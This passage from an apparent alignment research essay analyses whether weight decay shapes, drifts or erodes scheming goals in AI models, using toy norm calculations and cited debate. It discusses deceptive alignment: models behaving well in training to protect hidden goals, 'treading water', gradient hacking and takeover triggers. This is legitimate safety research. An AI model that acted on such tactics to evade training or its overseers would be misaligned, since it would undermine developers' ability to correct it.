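The commenter SoerenMind raised what seems to be the more serious difficulty. A schemer doesn't have to store "I should get high reward", because it can derive that by planning from its misaligned goal. Removing the misaligned goal therefore means storing "get high reward" in its place, which may be no simpler. Likewise, the weights would need a new readout to replace the old one, so their norm may be no smaller.

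SoerenMind also noted that the drift would stop once a goal had become as simple as it could, because deceptive alignment would then preserve it. More speculatively, goals built from concepts the model already has could incur little penalty from the beginning, and therefore be stable. Pretrained models represent many kinds of high-level states, and weight regularisation doesn't seem to prevent this.

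Ngo thought this wasn't implausible, but asked readers to imagine an agent that goes through a million episodes and starts each one by reasoning from its misaligned goal to the conclusion that it should act aligned. He argued that even a small penalty for having that goal would add up over many updates. The reasoning also takes run time that the network could use for something else.

A small difference in penalty adds up over many steps if a continuous downhill path connects one goal to the other. Without such a path, even a million episodes may leave the goal unchanged. Alex Turner, a researcher who studies how reinforcement learning shapes goals, asked why regularisation would move the weights from a paperclip goal to a staple goal, and said that this seemed to him non-obvious and probably false. Ngo restated his expectation that the weights drift towards the simpler of two models that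 perform the same, but he didn't give a mechanism.

### How decay could move a goal

No one in the thread works out the mechanism, but a toy calculation shows that one exists. Suppose the planner produces good behaviour whenever the signals it receives from long-term goals of any kind add up to 1. The paperclip feature has amplitude 3 and the staple feature has amplitude 4. At first the model reads only the paperclip feature. Decay then shrinks that readout by 1 per cent, a rate chosen to make the effect easy to see. The signal is now slightly too weak, so the loss rises, and its gradient strengthens both readouts, each in proportion to the amplitude of its feature.

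| Stage | Paperclip weight | Staple weight | Signal | Squared norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.3333 | 0 | 1 | 0.1111 |
| After one decay step | 0.3300 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.1089 |
| After the correction | 0.3312 | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.1097 |
| After many rounds | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.04 |

After one round the model behaves as it did before, but a little of its motivation now comes from staples. The process continues until the two weights deliver the full signal with the smallest possible penalty.

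So Turner's doubt has an answer in this simple case, but the drift doesn't end where Ngo's example suggests. A pure staple maximiser would need a squared norm of 0.0625, which is more than the mixture needs. At the end the model still gets 36 per cent of its signal from paperclips. With a single layer of readouts, the share that each feature supplies is

share = (its amplitude)² / (sum of squared amplitudes of all features that can supply the signal)

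The same formula applies when the rival is "get high reward" or the aligned goal. If one such rival has the same amplitude as the paperclip goal, each supplies half the signal. With nine rivals of equal amplitude, the paperclip goal supplies a tenth. In these cases the penalty reduces the hidden goal's contribution but doesn't eliminate it.

The result resembles another possibility, which Ngo thinks may be the most realistic. The misaligned goal could give rise to two drives, one towards reward and one towards aligned behaviour, and the outcome would depend on how the model reconciles them when they clash. A leftover paperclip drive with a tenth of the signal would change nothing in training, where every drive leads to the same action. It might still matter when the model gets a real chance to seize power, because the number of paperclips at stake would then be enormous.

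The calculation assumes that the staple feature is active when the correction happens. The gradient on a weight is the error signal multiplied by the activation that feeds the weight. A model working on a programming task is unlikely to represent staples, and if the staple feature is inactive, its readout gets no gradient. The whole correction then goes to the paperclip readout, which returns to where it was. So training may never move the model from one goal to the other, even if both motivate scheming equally well.

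This condition seems to help Ngo's second step more than his first. When a schemer decides to behave well, it presumably represents what the developers want and what they will reward, so those features are active then and can take over part of the signal. But Turner doubted that a schemer has to think about high reward. In common reinforcement learning methods, an update depends on whether an action did better or worse than predicted by a second component, called the critic. A model could protect its goals by doing about as well as the critic predicts, which Turner called "treading water". Ngo replied that this depends on whether the critic shares the model's goals, and that a separate critic would most likely rate treading water as worse than expected. Even a model that only treads water, however, needs some idea of what the developers expect of it, and that idea could serve as the substitute.

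The hidden goal also keeps its weights for as long as the good behaviour depends on it. If a schemer reasons from paperclips to good behaviour in every episode, the loss rises when decay weakens the paperclip readout, and the gradient restores it. The goal is more exposed to decay if good behaviour becomes a habit. In a separate note about the speed cost of scheming, Ngo supposes that capable systems wouldn't rederive the case for deception each time, because they would remember the conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, asked why gradient descent would produce this. If it does store the conclusion in the weights as "behave well", with no reference to paperclips, then the paperclip readout no longer helps reduce the loss and decay can shrink it. A schemer that saves time by remembering may therefore lose its reason for scheming. This doesn't happen if the schemer keeps the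 conclusion in written notes and still consults its goal when it reads them.

### Paths that training can't follow

Every mixture of paperclips and staples in the table produces good behaviour, so the loss stays flat apart from the small dips that the gradient repairs. Other ways of storing a goal don't allow mixtures. If the model kept its goal as an address in a database, as in one of Carlsmith's illustrations, a point halfway between two addresses would refer to nothing or to an unrelated concept. The loss would rise between them, and a reduction of a few hundredths in squared norm would rarely outweigh that rise. Ngo allows that a modular architecture might block the drift, and suggests that modularity may explain why the effect isn't very reliable in people.

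If a new dedicated goal circuit consists of two weights in series, both at zero, training can't begin to build it. The effect of each weight passes through the other, so neither receives any gradient. A readout from an existing, active feature can receive a gradient even when its weight is zero. If decay replaces a goal, the new goal will therefore most likely reuse the model's existing features.

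Goals might also be large bundles of habits with no separable part for the target. *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post about whether a preference for short, fast programs rules out scheming, argues that such a goal takes up much more space. It also argues that a model is then very unlikely to switch seamlessly from pursuing one objective directly to pursuing another through deception, because it starts without the habits for the new objective. That switch would create a schemer, and the reverse switch looks easier. A schemer with a perfect training record already has the habits of good behaviour, so it has less to build when it loses its hidden goal than an aligned model has when it acquires one.

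The step from a short-term goal to scheming may be blocked too. Making a goal slightly more long-term doesn't give a model enough reason to behave well now to gain power much later, and it may distract the model from its current task. So even if Hubinger is right that some scheming goal adds less to the penalty than the aligned goal, weight decay may be unable to move an aligned model to that scheming goal.

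Carlsmith doubts crystallisation for a reason unrelated to weight penalties. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's neurons to make good brick-stacking more likely. If crystallisation is right, the altruist can protect altruistic values by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the altruist would come to love good brickwork and be revolted by crooked walls, because values and skills are tangled together and the machine can't easily change one without the other. This supports Ngo's conclusion that playing a role can change whoever plays it. But only reward changes the altruist in this example, so it is no evidence that weight decay would have the same effect.

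### What a schemer needs besides its goal

Besides having an unusual goal, a schemer spends resources on reasoning that Carlsmith says other models can skip: thinking about the training process, working out that good behaviour serves its goal, and checking whether now is a good time to defect. If this waste affects the gradients, gradient descent should favour models that do without such reasoning.

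A model that already has a good world model and a general planner needs no extra weights to think about training and strategy. The check for opportunities is more likely to need its own weights. If it used 50 weights of 0.2, it would add 2 to the squared norm, eighteen times the 0.111 added by a readout for the goal. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that even modest scheming machinery could add more to the norm than the differences between goals discussed so far.

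The effect of decay on such a check depends on how the model behaves without it. Suppose the model behaves well by default and defects only if the check finds an opening. Training contains no real openings, so the check never affects behaviour, the loss gradient does not maintain its weights, and decay shrinks them. The model may end up with a hidden goal and no trigger for acting on it. Now suppose the model would defect by default, and the check stops it whenever someone is watching. Weakening this check would cause bad behaviour in training, so the gradient maintains it. But weakening the urge to defect would also prevent that behaviour, and decay favours this solution because it makes both sets of weights unnecessary.

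Ngo has himself argued that a takeover trigger would be hard to remove. A rule such as "when you see X, initiate the world takeover plan" is a tiny fraction of what a capable model knows, so he thinks it would be hard to regularise away without losing most of the model's knowledge. This seems right for a pressure that removes information indiscriminately, but weight decay is paired with a loss that restores the weights training uses. Facts about chemistry keep their weights because they help with chemistry questions, whereas the loss does nothing to maintain a trigger that is never set off in training, however small it is. Ngo's argument is stronger if the trigger has no weights of its own, for instance because the model's general planner would recognise the opportunity when it came.

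Scheming also takes computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews whether a preference for fast models could prevent deception. In one proposal it covers, a deceptive model has to represent the intended goal in addition to its own while it carries out the task, so a sharp enough speed penalty might eliminate the extra thinking. The review also gives a rebuttal that, with enough task variety and large enough models, both speed and simplicity select for systems that learn how to learn, so a speed penalty would not exclude them. Under weight decay, the extra thinking can hurt a schemer only through the loss, when it uses layers or written reasoning that the task needed.

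### A schemer that expects to change

If the drift is real, a capable schemer might foresee it. A paperclip maximiser that expects training to turn it into a staple maximiser has much less reason to behave well for the sake of future paperclips. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies to the staple maximiser. If it also stopped behaving well, for fear of turning into something else, it would earn less reward and training wouldn't move towards it. The paperclip maximiser's goal would then be safe, and it could go back to scheming. But the staple maximiser could do the same, which would put the paperclip maximiser's goal in danger again. Carlsmith suspects that the strategy works for all of these goals or for none, and guesses that a model which knew its goal would change in this way wouldn't scheme.

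A schemer might tolerate a smaller change to its goal. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip maximiser that training turns into a blue-paperclip maximiser. The original would rather not waste resources on blue paint, but it would still much prefer this successor to one with no interest in paperclips. The mixture in the table falls between these two successors, so the schemer might find it worthwhile to behave well for some years if its successor would still get 36 per cent of its motivation from paperclips.

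Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that a schemer could instead ask what sort of model it should be. It would reason that its goal might be the one training favours most, and that in that case it should make sure its loss is good too. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think this if it can tell that its goal could still be simpler. The reasoning better fits a schemer whose goal has already finished drifting, which is the case in which SoerenMind expected deception to preserve goals.

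The schemer could also try to defend its goal directly, through a policy of checking whether it still wants paperclips and failing at its task if it doesn't, so that any change to the goal would hurt performance. Researchers often call this gradient hacking, and Ngo lists it as a reason his argument might fail. Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, partly because the policy has to react to tiny changes in the goal, and partly because training might delete the policy. Decay makes it harder still. While the goal stays intact, the connection between the check and the failure does nothing in training, so decay shrinks it. If the goal then weakens slightly and the model begins to fail, training can lower the loss either by restoring the goal or by weakening that connection further.

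## The case that the penalty favours goals spread over many features

When several features can each supply a goal's signal, the readout with the smallest squared norm uses all of them. This is why, in the gold-coin example, reading four surface features added a quarter as much to the penalty as reading "gold coin" alone. It is also why, in the drift example, a pure paperclip maximiser ended up with a mixture of paperclips and staples.

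### Why spreading lowers the penalty

Suppose *k* features all carry a goal's target, meaning that they are all present whenever the target is. Each has amplitude *a*, their directions are perpendicular, and training leaves them as they are (the answer can change if training adjusts the features too). The goal needs a signal of strength *g*, so the weights on the features have to satisfy

*a* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) = *g*

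Take any two weights that differ by 2*e* and set both to their average. The signal stays the same and the sum of squares falls by 2*e*². The cheapest readout therefore has equal weights of *g*/(*ka*), and its squared norm is

*k* × (*g*/(*ka*))² = *g*²/(*ka*²)

The penalty falls in proportion to 1/*k*. For *a* = 3 and *g* = 1:

| Features | Weight on each | Added squared norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
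| 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0333 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00333 | 0.00111 |

When *k* perpendicular features of amplitude *a* appear together, they form one pattern of length *a*√*k*, which the readout can use as a single large feature. Reading a hundred such features of amplitude 3 therefore incurs the same weight-norm penalty as reading one feature of amplitude 30.

Overlap between features lowers the penalty for a diffuse readout, although it raises the penalty for a precise one, which has to cancel the neighbouring features. If ten features of amplitude 3 have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, their combined pattern is longer than it would be without overlap, so reading it adds 0.006 to the penalty instead of 0.011.

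Ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the squares of its coefficients, behaves the same way. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that identical variables get identical ridge coefficients and that the penalty brings the coefficients of correlated variables closer together. The preference for spreading comes from the squaring. The lasso, which penalises absolute values instead, sets some coefficients to zero. In the example above, the lasso penalty would be *g*/*a* for one feature or a hundred, so it gives no reason to spread the goal out. If one feature had a larger amplitude than the rest, the lasso would put the whole signal on it.

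So far the goal has received its full signal, but training with a real penalty gives up some of that signal for smaller weights. If the loss is the squared shortfall in the signal and λ is the penalty strength, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty deliver a fraction *ka*²/(*ka*² + λ) of *g*. With *a* = 3 and λ = 1, that is 90 per cent for one feature and 98.9 per cent for ten. A goal spread over more features therefore adds less to the norm and also loses less of its signal to the penalty.

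### A strong proxy and a weak intended feature

Features that correlate with a target in training can differ in amplitude and in what they represent. Suppose the feature for what the developers intended has amplitude 1, a proxy that always agrees with it in training has amplitude 3, and the goal needs a signal of 1.

| Readout | Weight on intended feature | Weight on proxy | Added squared norm | Signal from proxy |
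| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended feature alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Proxy alone | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 100% |
| Cheapest blend | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 90% |

As with the paperclips and staples, each feature's share of the signal is proportional to its squared amplitude. All three readouts behave identically in training. Outside training, a planner that ranked outcomes by the blended signal would give up the intended feature entirely for a proxy increase of just over a ninth.

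Redundancy can make up for low amplitude. Nine features of amplitude 1 that all track the intended target would together supply half the signal, and the total penalty would fall to 0.056. But many features can also track a proxy. The penalty depends on how strong the features are and how many there are. Whether they track the intended target or the proxy affects only the loss, and only if training includes cases where the two differ.

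There may also be more proxies to choose from than intended features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that, if a task has a core feature, any model with some correct and some wrong predictions has at least one shortcut feature related to that feature. It also says that core features can be extremely scarce, while many factors can give rise to shortcuts. The theorem establishes only that a shortcut exists, not its amplitude, so we can't use it to determine how large the proxy's share would be.

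Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, similarly separate correctness from ease of use. They call a feature predictive if it reliably indicates the right answer in training, and available if a network can easily extract and use it. In their set-up, availability depends partly on a scaling factor, which covers both the feature's magnitude and how often the input repeats it. For a two-layer linear network in the limit of large width, they derive a predictor that weights each feature by its amplitude times a number that grows with its predictivity. With equal predictivity and amplitudes of 1 and 3, the larger feature supplies nine times as much of the output, as in the table.

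Yet they conclude that linear networks are unbiased. They test whether rescaling a feature changes how the network divides its reliance between the two features. In their linear case, rescaling only makes all the predictions larger or smaller together, so the test doesn't detect the nine-to-one split. Their experiments also found little bias in linear models, probably because the two features disagreed on some training examples, so the data largely determined how much weight each should get. In the table, the data doesn't favour either feature, so amplitude determines the split.

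Networks with ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs, did show a bias towards strong features. In the theory, such a network relies more on the feature with the larger product of amplitude and predictivity term. It would rely more on a feature that is right 70 per cent of the time than on one that is right 90 per cent of the time if the first feature's amplitude were more than about 2.4 times as large. The analysis includes no weight penalty, so this pressure towards strong features is separate from the one from weight decay and could add to it.

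Other regularisation methods may not favour high-amplitude features. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so the rest have to compensate. Hastie shows that in linear regression this acts like a ridge penalty in which the penalty on each coefficient grows with the squared size of its variable. In the proxy example, this exactly cancels the advantage of amplitude, so the intended feature and the proxy would each supply half the signal. Dropout therefore still favours redundancy, but it doesn't favour features with higher amplitude.

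### When the proxy is sometimes wrong

One clean counterexample can remove the proxy from the blend. Suppose each feature is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the output must be at least 1 on the correct side for every training example. If the proxy is wrong on one example, the intended feature has to outweigh it there, so any positive weight on the proxy requires a larger weight on the intended feature. The readout with the smallest norm therefore puts a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the proxy.

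This assumes that the network has no other inputs to use. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a linear classifier with three kinds of input. A stable feature always matches the label, so it would give perfect accuracy on its own. A shortcut with a larger amplitude matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the remaining inputs are random noise. Even without an explicit penalty, gradient descent on such data converges towards the smallest-norm weights that classify every example with a sufficient margin. Puli and colleagues prove that these weights rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is strong enough, there are enough noise inputs, and the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data.

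The network can do this with little increase in the norm because it memorises the exceptions by their noise. With the blend in the table, an exception gets 0.1 from the intended feature and −0.9 from the proxy, so it needs another 1.8 to reach the required output of 1. If there are 300 noise inputs of typical size 1, a readout of one example's noise can supply this while adding only 1.8²/300, or about 0.011, to the norm. The blend's norm is 0.9 lower than that of the intended feature alone, and memorising about 80 exceptions would add that much back. This rough calculation ignores interference between the exceptions, and the best blend would shift gradually towards the intended feature as exceptions accumulated.

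Adding a few training episodes in which a proxy fails may therefore not be enough if the model can recognise those episodes individually. Memorising an exception is useful only if the model meets it again, so the problem should matter most where training repeats its examples. One encouraging case is the video-game agent that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the agent's behaviour.

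Puli and colleagues also show that the preference for shortcuts depends on the loss. If every example must have the same margin, rather than at least a minimum margin, a readout that relies on the shortcut fails because it gives ordinary examples a larger margin than exceptions. They prove that, with more examples than inputs, only the stable feature can meet this requirement. Their experiments with classifiers support the idea, but the proof covers a task for which an exactly right feature exists, and developers can't assume that a language model has such a feature for the goal they intend.

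### What each kind of goal can draw on

An aligned goal incurs a small weight-norm penalty if many strong features track what the developers intended. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining on human text requires a model to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes them more likely to structure its motives, though the essay acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Learning these concepts early matters for the penalty if it gives later computations time to build on their features and enlarge them. However, a model also learns about politeness, flattery and sounding confident from the same text, and the features for those could be early and strong too.

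A proxy gets its share because it correlates with the intended target, so it can enter a goal that is mostly aligned. Several proxies are less dangerous than one if they fail in different situations. With ten equally strong features, a failure in one removes a tenth of the signal. But a planner that searches for high-scoring outcomes won't sample these failures at random. It may find outcomes where many of the proxies are strongly present and the intended target is absent.

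For a scheming goal, the features don't have to track the intended target or the reward, because the good behaviour comes from planning. They only have to distinguish some long-term outcomes from others, since a signal that is equally strong for every outcome gives the planner no basis for preferring one. A schemer's goal can also be spread over many features. Forty features related to winning, growth, status and control, each of amplitude 5, could supply a signal of 1 with a squared weight norm of only 0.001.

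However, redundancy in the aligned goal lowers the cap on how much a schemer can reduce the penalty. The cap was 0.111 when the aligned goal read one feature of amplitude 3. With ten such features it is 0.011, and with a hundred it is 0.001. The schemer still has a wider choice of goals, but this can reduce the penalty only slightly, so small differences in the loss or in the machinery for scheming become more likely to decide the outcome.

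This result also weakens the comparison between pure types. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists three central families of motives that produce the behaviour training favours. Fitness-seekers want influence over what the model does in deployment, or something closely tied to gaining it, such as reward. Schemers want something that such influence would bring about. Kludges are combinations of more distant motives that together lead to the same behaviour. Under a squared-norm penalty with fixed features, a kludge could have the smallest readout of the three, because it can draw on every feature the others use and on additional ones.

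### Goals as weighted combinations of concepts

In a comment on Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the forum user RobertKirk argues that a model's planner, world model and goal all use the same internal concepts, so the goal would be a "(weighted combination of) concept(s) in the internal ontology", where the ontology is the model's stock of concepts. This is closely analogous to a diffuse readout. RobertKirk concludes that such a goal is very simple to specify, and that an aligned goal is probably about as simple as the simplest scheming one.

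RobertKirk is discussing complexity, not weight norms, but a linear readout does compute a weighted combination. Complexity and weight norm diverge once the combination gets long. At Carlsmith's 50 bits per concept, a goal that combines a hundred concepts takes 5,000 bits just to name them, a hundred times as many as a goal with one concept. If the concepts have equal amplitudes and appear together, its squared norm is a hundredth of the one-concept goal's. Hubinger's typical schemer wants one thing that is easy to describe, such as paperclips, and weight decay gives no particular advantage to such a goal.

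RobertKirk also doubts that a model's goals would lag far behind its understanding. In one of Hubinger's stories, the model comes to understand what the developers want while its goals are still crude proxies. Turning those proxies into long-term goals then brings a large and sudden improvement in training performance, because the model starts using its understanding to scheme. But RobertKirk expects that if goals and understanding share representations, the goals will shift smoothly as the model's understanding of the training objective improves.

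The blend gives one way this could happen. If the proxy's amplitude stays at 3 while the intended feature's grows from 1 to 3 to 9, and decay has time to rebalance the weights at each stage, the intended feature's share of the signal rises from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent. No step requires the model to abandon one goal and adopt another. The outcome still depends on whether the intended feature grows relative to the proxy. Better understanding doesn't guarantee this, because a model could represent a concept more accurately without representing it more strongly.

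Some evidence suggests that networks connect features to actions this way. Hubinger mentions work on game-playing models in which researchers found a gold-coin detector connected to the agent's actions. That fits a goal that reads a feature, but it doesn't establish whether the detector was the whole goal or one contributor among many.

It may also be a mistake to ask which of the contributors is the real goal. Belrose and Pope discuss a frog that snaps at flies in an environment where flies and small black dots nearly always occur together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two the frog was aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that real representations are always fuzzy, and that the practical question is whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. The blended readout fits their description, since nothing in it settles whether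 the model's "real" goal is the intended thing or the proxy.

But a fuzzy goal can still be badly misaligned, because its weights determine what happens when the two differ, and the 9-to-1 split predicts different choices from a 1-to-9 split. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motives behind it.

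### Whether a blend can drive a long-term plan

The main objection to this case is that a goal assembled from many features may be too incoherent to support years of planning. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two ends of a spectrum. A cleanly goal-directed model has the separate goal slot that Belrose and Pope doubt. In a messy model, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and the model's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and capabilities. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

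A messy model may be good at its work. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader with well-trained instincts, who will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts would work badly in cryptocurrency. Local heuristics are more useful when a model must act quickly within a narrow range of tasks, while varied tasks favour explicit reasoning.

A diffuse goal doesn't have to be messy in this sense. If a hundred features feed into one signal and a general planner uses that signal to compare outcomes, the model can rank any set of outcomes consistently, even if its target is impossible to describe in a sentence. The objection is therefore weaker against a weighted sum of features than against a collection of separate habits.

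Spreading a goal over many features lowers the penalty only if those features are active at the same time. Suppose a model has ten kinds of task and a separate feature of amplitude 3 for each, with only one active at a time. Each feature then has to supply the whole signal, so the ten readouts add 10 × 0.111 = 1.11 to the squared norm. A single feature of the same amplitude that was active in all ten kinds of task would add 0.111. If the model has both the general feature and the ten specific ones, the combination with the smallest squared norm adds 0.101 and takes 91 per cent of its signal from the general feature.

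So the penalty favours redundancy within a situation and generality across situations. One view, which Redwood Research sets out alongside several rivals, is that reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns into a model. Training may well produce such a combination, because local habits can reduce the loss more quickly or predict the right action better. But the 1/*k* result gives no reason to expect it, and the calculation across tasks counts against it.

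Even a consistent ranking may not be enough for scheming. Carlsmith thinks there is at least some case that schemers need cleaner goal-directedness than other models. A model trained to answer short requests helpfully can earn much of its reward through good habits, but a schemer's good behaviour has to respond to strategic reasoning, so it can't be entirely habitual. Belrose and Pope regard modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and they think the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming involves would be hard to implement in a shallow network.

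Mixed motives might also make a schemer worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do worse than Fred despite his best efforts, because his compassion makes him hesitate and distracts him. A diffuse schemer could have the same problem if some of the features in its goal conflict with its training tasks. The loss would then rise, and training would weaken those features' readouts.

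Carlsmith replies that a messy mind can still seek power, as humans do. People work as spies in governments they despise, and many others do a job well only for the money. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay adds that assuming a very powerful AI already means assuming it can plan and deceive over long periods, so doubts about that ability don't count against scheming in particular. These replies show that a model with mixed motives could scheme, but not that it would. The people in the examples also reason far more explicitly than a bundle of habits would allow.

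Whether a model with a diffuse goal would try to seize power depends largely on how strongly each part of the goal can respond to the opportunity. Suppose honesty, helpfulness and similar features supply 0.9 of the signal, and a long-term desire for control supplies the other 0.1. A plan to deceive the developers could lose most of the 0.9. If each feature has a maximum strength, so that the desire for control can add at most another 0.1, the plan scores worse than continuing to behave well. Without such a maximum, a large enough gain in control could outweigh everything else, as with the leftover paperclip drive.

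The blend might also change once the model thinks about it. A model that notices a conflict between two of its drives could decide that one of them reflects what it really values and act only on that one. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names reflection and deliberation as the most important influences on motives that its account of training leaves out, and the norm calculation leaves them out too. A model could make this decision in its written reasoning without any change to its weights, so weight decay would have no direct effect on the decision.

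## When reuse spreads a goal out and when it concentrates it

Spreading a goal over *k* features divides its penalty by *k* only if the features already exist and training doesn't change them. Neither condition holds during pretraining, because the network builds its features at the same time as everything that uses them, and a penalty on the weights can enlarge a feature, merge it with another or remove it. During fine-tuning (for example, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), the features exist from the start but can still change. Whether the penalty spreads a goal out or concentrates it depends on which of these situations the goal forms in.

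### From squared weights to a group penalty

Suppose first that the features and the goal train together in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each neuron has input weights, which determine what it detects, and one output weight for each of the network's outputs. One output is the goal's signal and the rest belong to the world model.

Doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its activation, so halving its output weights then leaves the network's function unchanged. The squared norm does change, so the penalty is smallest at one particular scaling. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) derives the effect on the penalty, and *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) gives a similar derivation.

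Let *z* be the length of the neuron's vector of input weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let *m* be the vector of the neuron's uses, meaning its output weights multiplied by *z*. This vector describes how strongly the neuron affects each output, and rescaling doesn't change it. The output weights are then *m*/*z*, so the neuron adds

*z*² + |*m*|²/*z*²

to the squared norm, where |*m*| is the length of *m*. The sum is smallest when *z*² = |*m*|. Both terms then equal |*m*|, and the neuron adds 2|*m*|. For the whole network,

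smallest squared norm = 2 × (|*m*₁| + |*m*₂| + … + |*m*ₙ|)

This is a group penalty, which takes the length of the vector of all uses of each feature and sums those lengths over features. The earlier calculation of how large a heavily used feature should become was the special case where every use had the same strength.

If the world model uses a feature at strength *u* and the goal uses it at strength *g*, the vector of uses has length √(*u*² + *g*²). The goal's marginal norm cost is therefore 2√(*u*² + *g*²) − 2*u*. Let the world model use each of its features at strength 1, and let the goal need a total signal of 1:

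| Source of the goal's signal | Norm without the goal | Norm with the goal | Marginal norm cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dedicated neuron | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One world-model feature | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| Four world-model features, a quarter each | 8.00 | 8.25 | 0.25 |

If the features were fixed, reading one of them would add 1 and reading four would add 0.25. Letting the features adjust matters for the single feature, because the goal uses it as heavily as the world model does and the network can lower the penalty by enlarging it. Adjustment makes almost no difference when the world model uses the feature much more heavily than the goal does. A feature of amplitude 3, as in the gold-coin example, corresponds to a world-model use of 9, and reading it adds 0.1108 if the features can adjust and 0.1111 if they are fixed.

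The blends from the earlier sections also occur here. When several features carry the same signal, the combination with the smallest weight-norm penalty uses each in proportion to *u*. Since *u* is the square of the amplitude, a proxy with amplitude 3 supplies 90 per cent of the signal when the intended feature has amplitude 1.

A dedicated neuron does worse than these blends. Each extra unit of signal from it adds 2 to the norm, however small its contribution, whereas a feature the world model already uses always adds less than 2. A dedicated neuron would be worth including only if it responded more than 1.4 times as strongly to the target, for the same input weights, as the single shared feature. Against the four shared features, it would have to respond more than 4.1 times as strongly.

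### Copies don't help

A network can't lower the penalty by copying a feature and spreading the goal evenly over the copies. Suppose the world model uses a feature at strength 1, and the network splits it into four identical neurons, each supplying a quarter of the world model's use and a quarter of the goal's. Each neuron adds 0.71 to the penalty, for a total of 2.83, the same as the single shared feature. If instead one copy serves only the world model and another serves only the goal, the total is 4.00, and merging them lowers the penalty by 1.17.

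The four features in the table reduced the penalty because the world model used each of them at full strength, for a combined use of 4. So spreading a goal over several features lowers the penalty only if the world model needs those features separately. It needs "round" and "flat" separately if its data includes round things that aren't flat, but the data that shapes the goal doesn't have to include such things. A model could read about gold cupcakes throughout pretraining, which would lead it to keep separate features for the properties of a coin, and then learn its goal in an environment without cupcakes. In that environment, the diffuse proxy would incur a small penalty and make no mistakes.

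The penalty also favors merging near-copies. Shenouda and colleagues consider two neurons that have nearly the same input weights but feed different outputs. They prove that, if the input weights are close enough, routing both sets of outputs through one neuron lowers the sum of loss and penalty. How close they must be depends on the data and the penalty strength. A readout from the world model's coin detector would therefore replace a dedicated detector that closely resembles it. The theorem doesn't cover a dedicated detector that identifies coins quite differently.

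In a small simulation, networks with 150 hidden neurons were trained on 50 data points, each with three outputs generated by a random five-neuron network. With weight decay, five neurons were active at the end of training, and all three outputs used them. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, 85 neurons were active, and with no penalty, 130 were. Training took two million steps, so the result shows what weight decay eventually produces on an easy problem but gives little evidence of how quickly it does so.

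Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary training stops well short of the minimum. After training AlexNet, an older image classifier, with weight decay, they solved a separate optimisation problem to find weights with a smaller norm for its last hidden layer. The number of neurons in that layer fell from 4,096 to 555 and the squared norm of the whole network fell by 16 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The training loss was also slightly lower, so the original weights can't have been the best available under the penalty. A network that still contains thousands of unnecessary neurons could also contain an unnecessary goal circuit. In VGG-19, another image classifier, the same procedure cut the layer from 512 neurons to 99 but reduced the squared norm by only 0.2 per cent, so how far the norm can be reduced varies a lot between networks.

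### A goal among many other uses

A language model's features serve far more than one other purpose. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, examine how the group penalty looks to one task when the network has many. If the other tasks' combined use of a neuron has length *c*, then for a small use *g*

√(*g*² + *c*²) ≈ *c* + *g*²/(2*c*)

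The first term is present with or without the new task, so the new task's share of the penalty grows with the square of its use, as with a ridge penalty on fixed features. In a network with a single task, *c* = 0 and the penalty grows in proportion to |*g*|.

They prove a version of this for large numbers of tasks. With high probability, a single task's objective differs from one with a squared penalty by an amount that shrinks like the number of tasks to the power −1/4. This is slow, since the bound with 10,000 tasks is still a tenth of what it is with one. The proof also treats the tasks as interchangeable, and a goal may not be a typical task, because it could need a much stronger signal than any one prediction does. The approximation above depends on whether the goal's use of each feature is small compared with all the other uses together, which seems likely for heavily used features.

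The squared penalty makes it easy for a goal to spread across many features. With *u* = 1, a goal use of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so the goal can draw slightly on any feature that helps at all. Shenouda and colleagues similarly observe that, at the minimum, a neuron typically contributes either to every output or to none. A goal trained alongside a rich world model would then stay concentrated on a few features only if the data penalised the use of extra ones.

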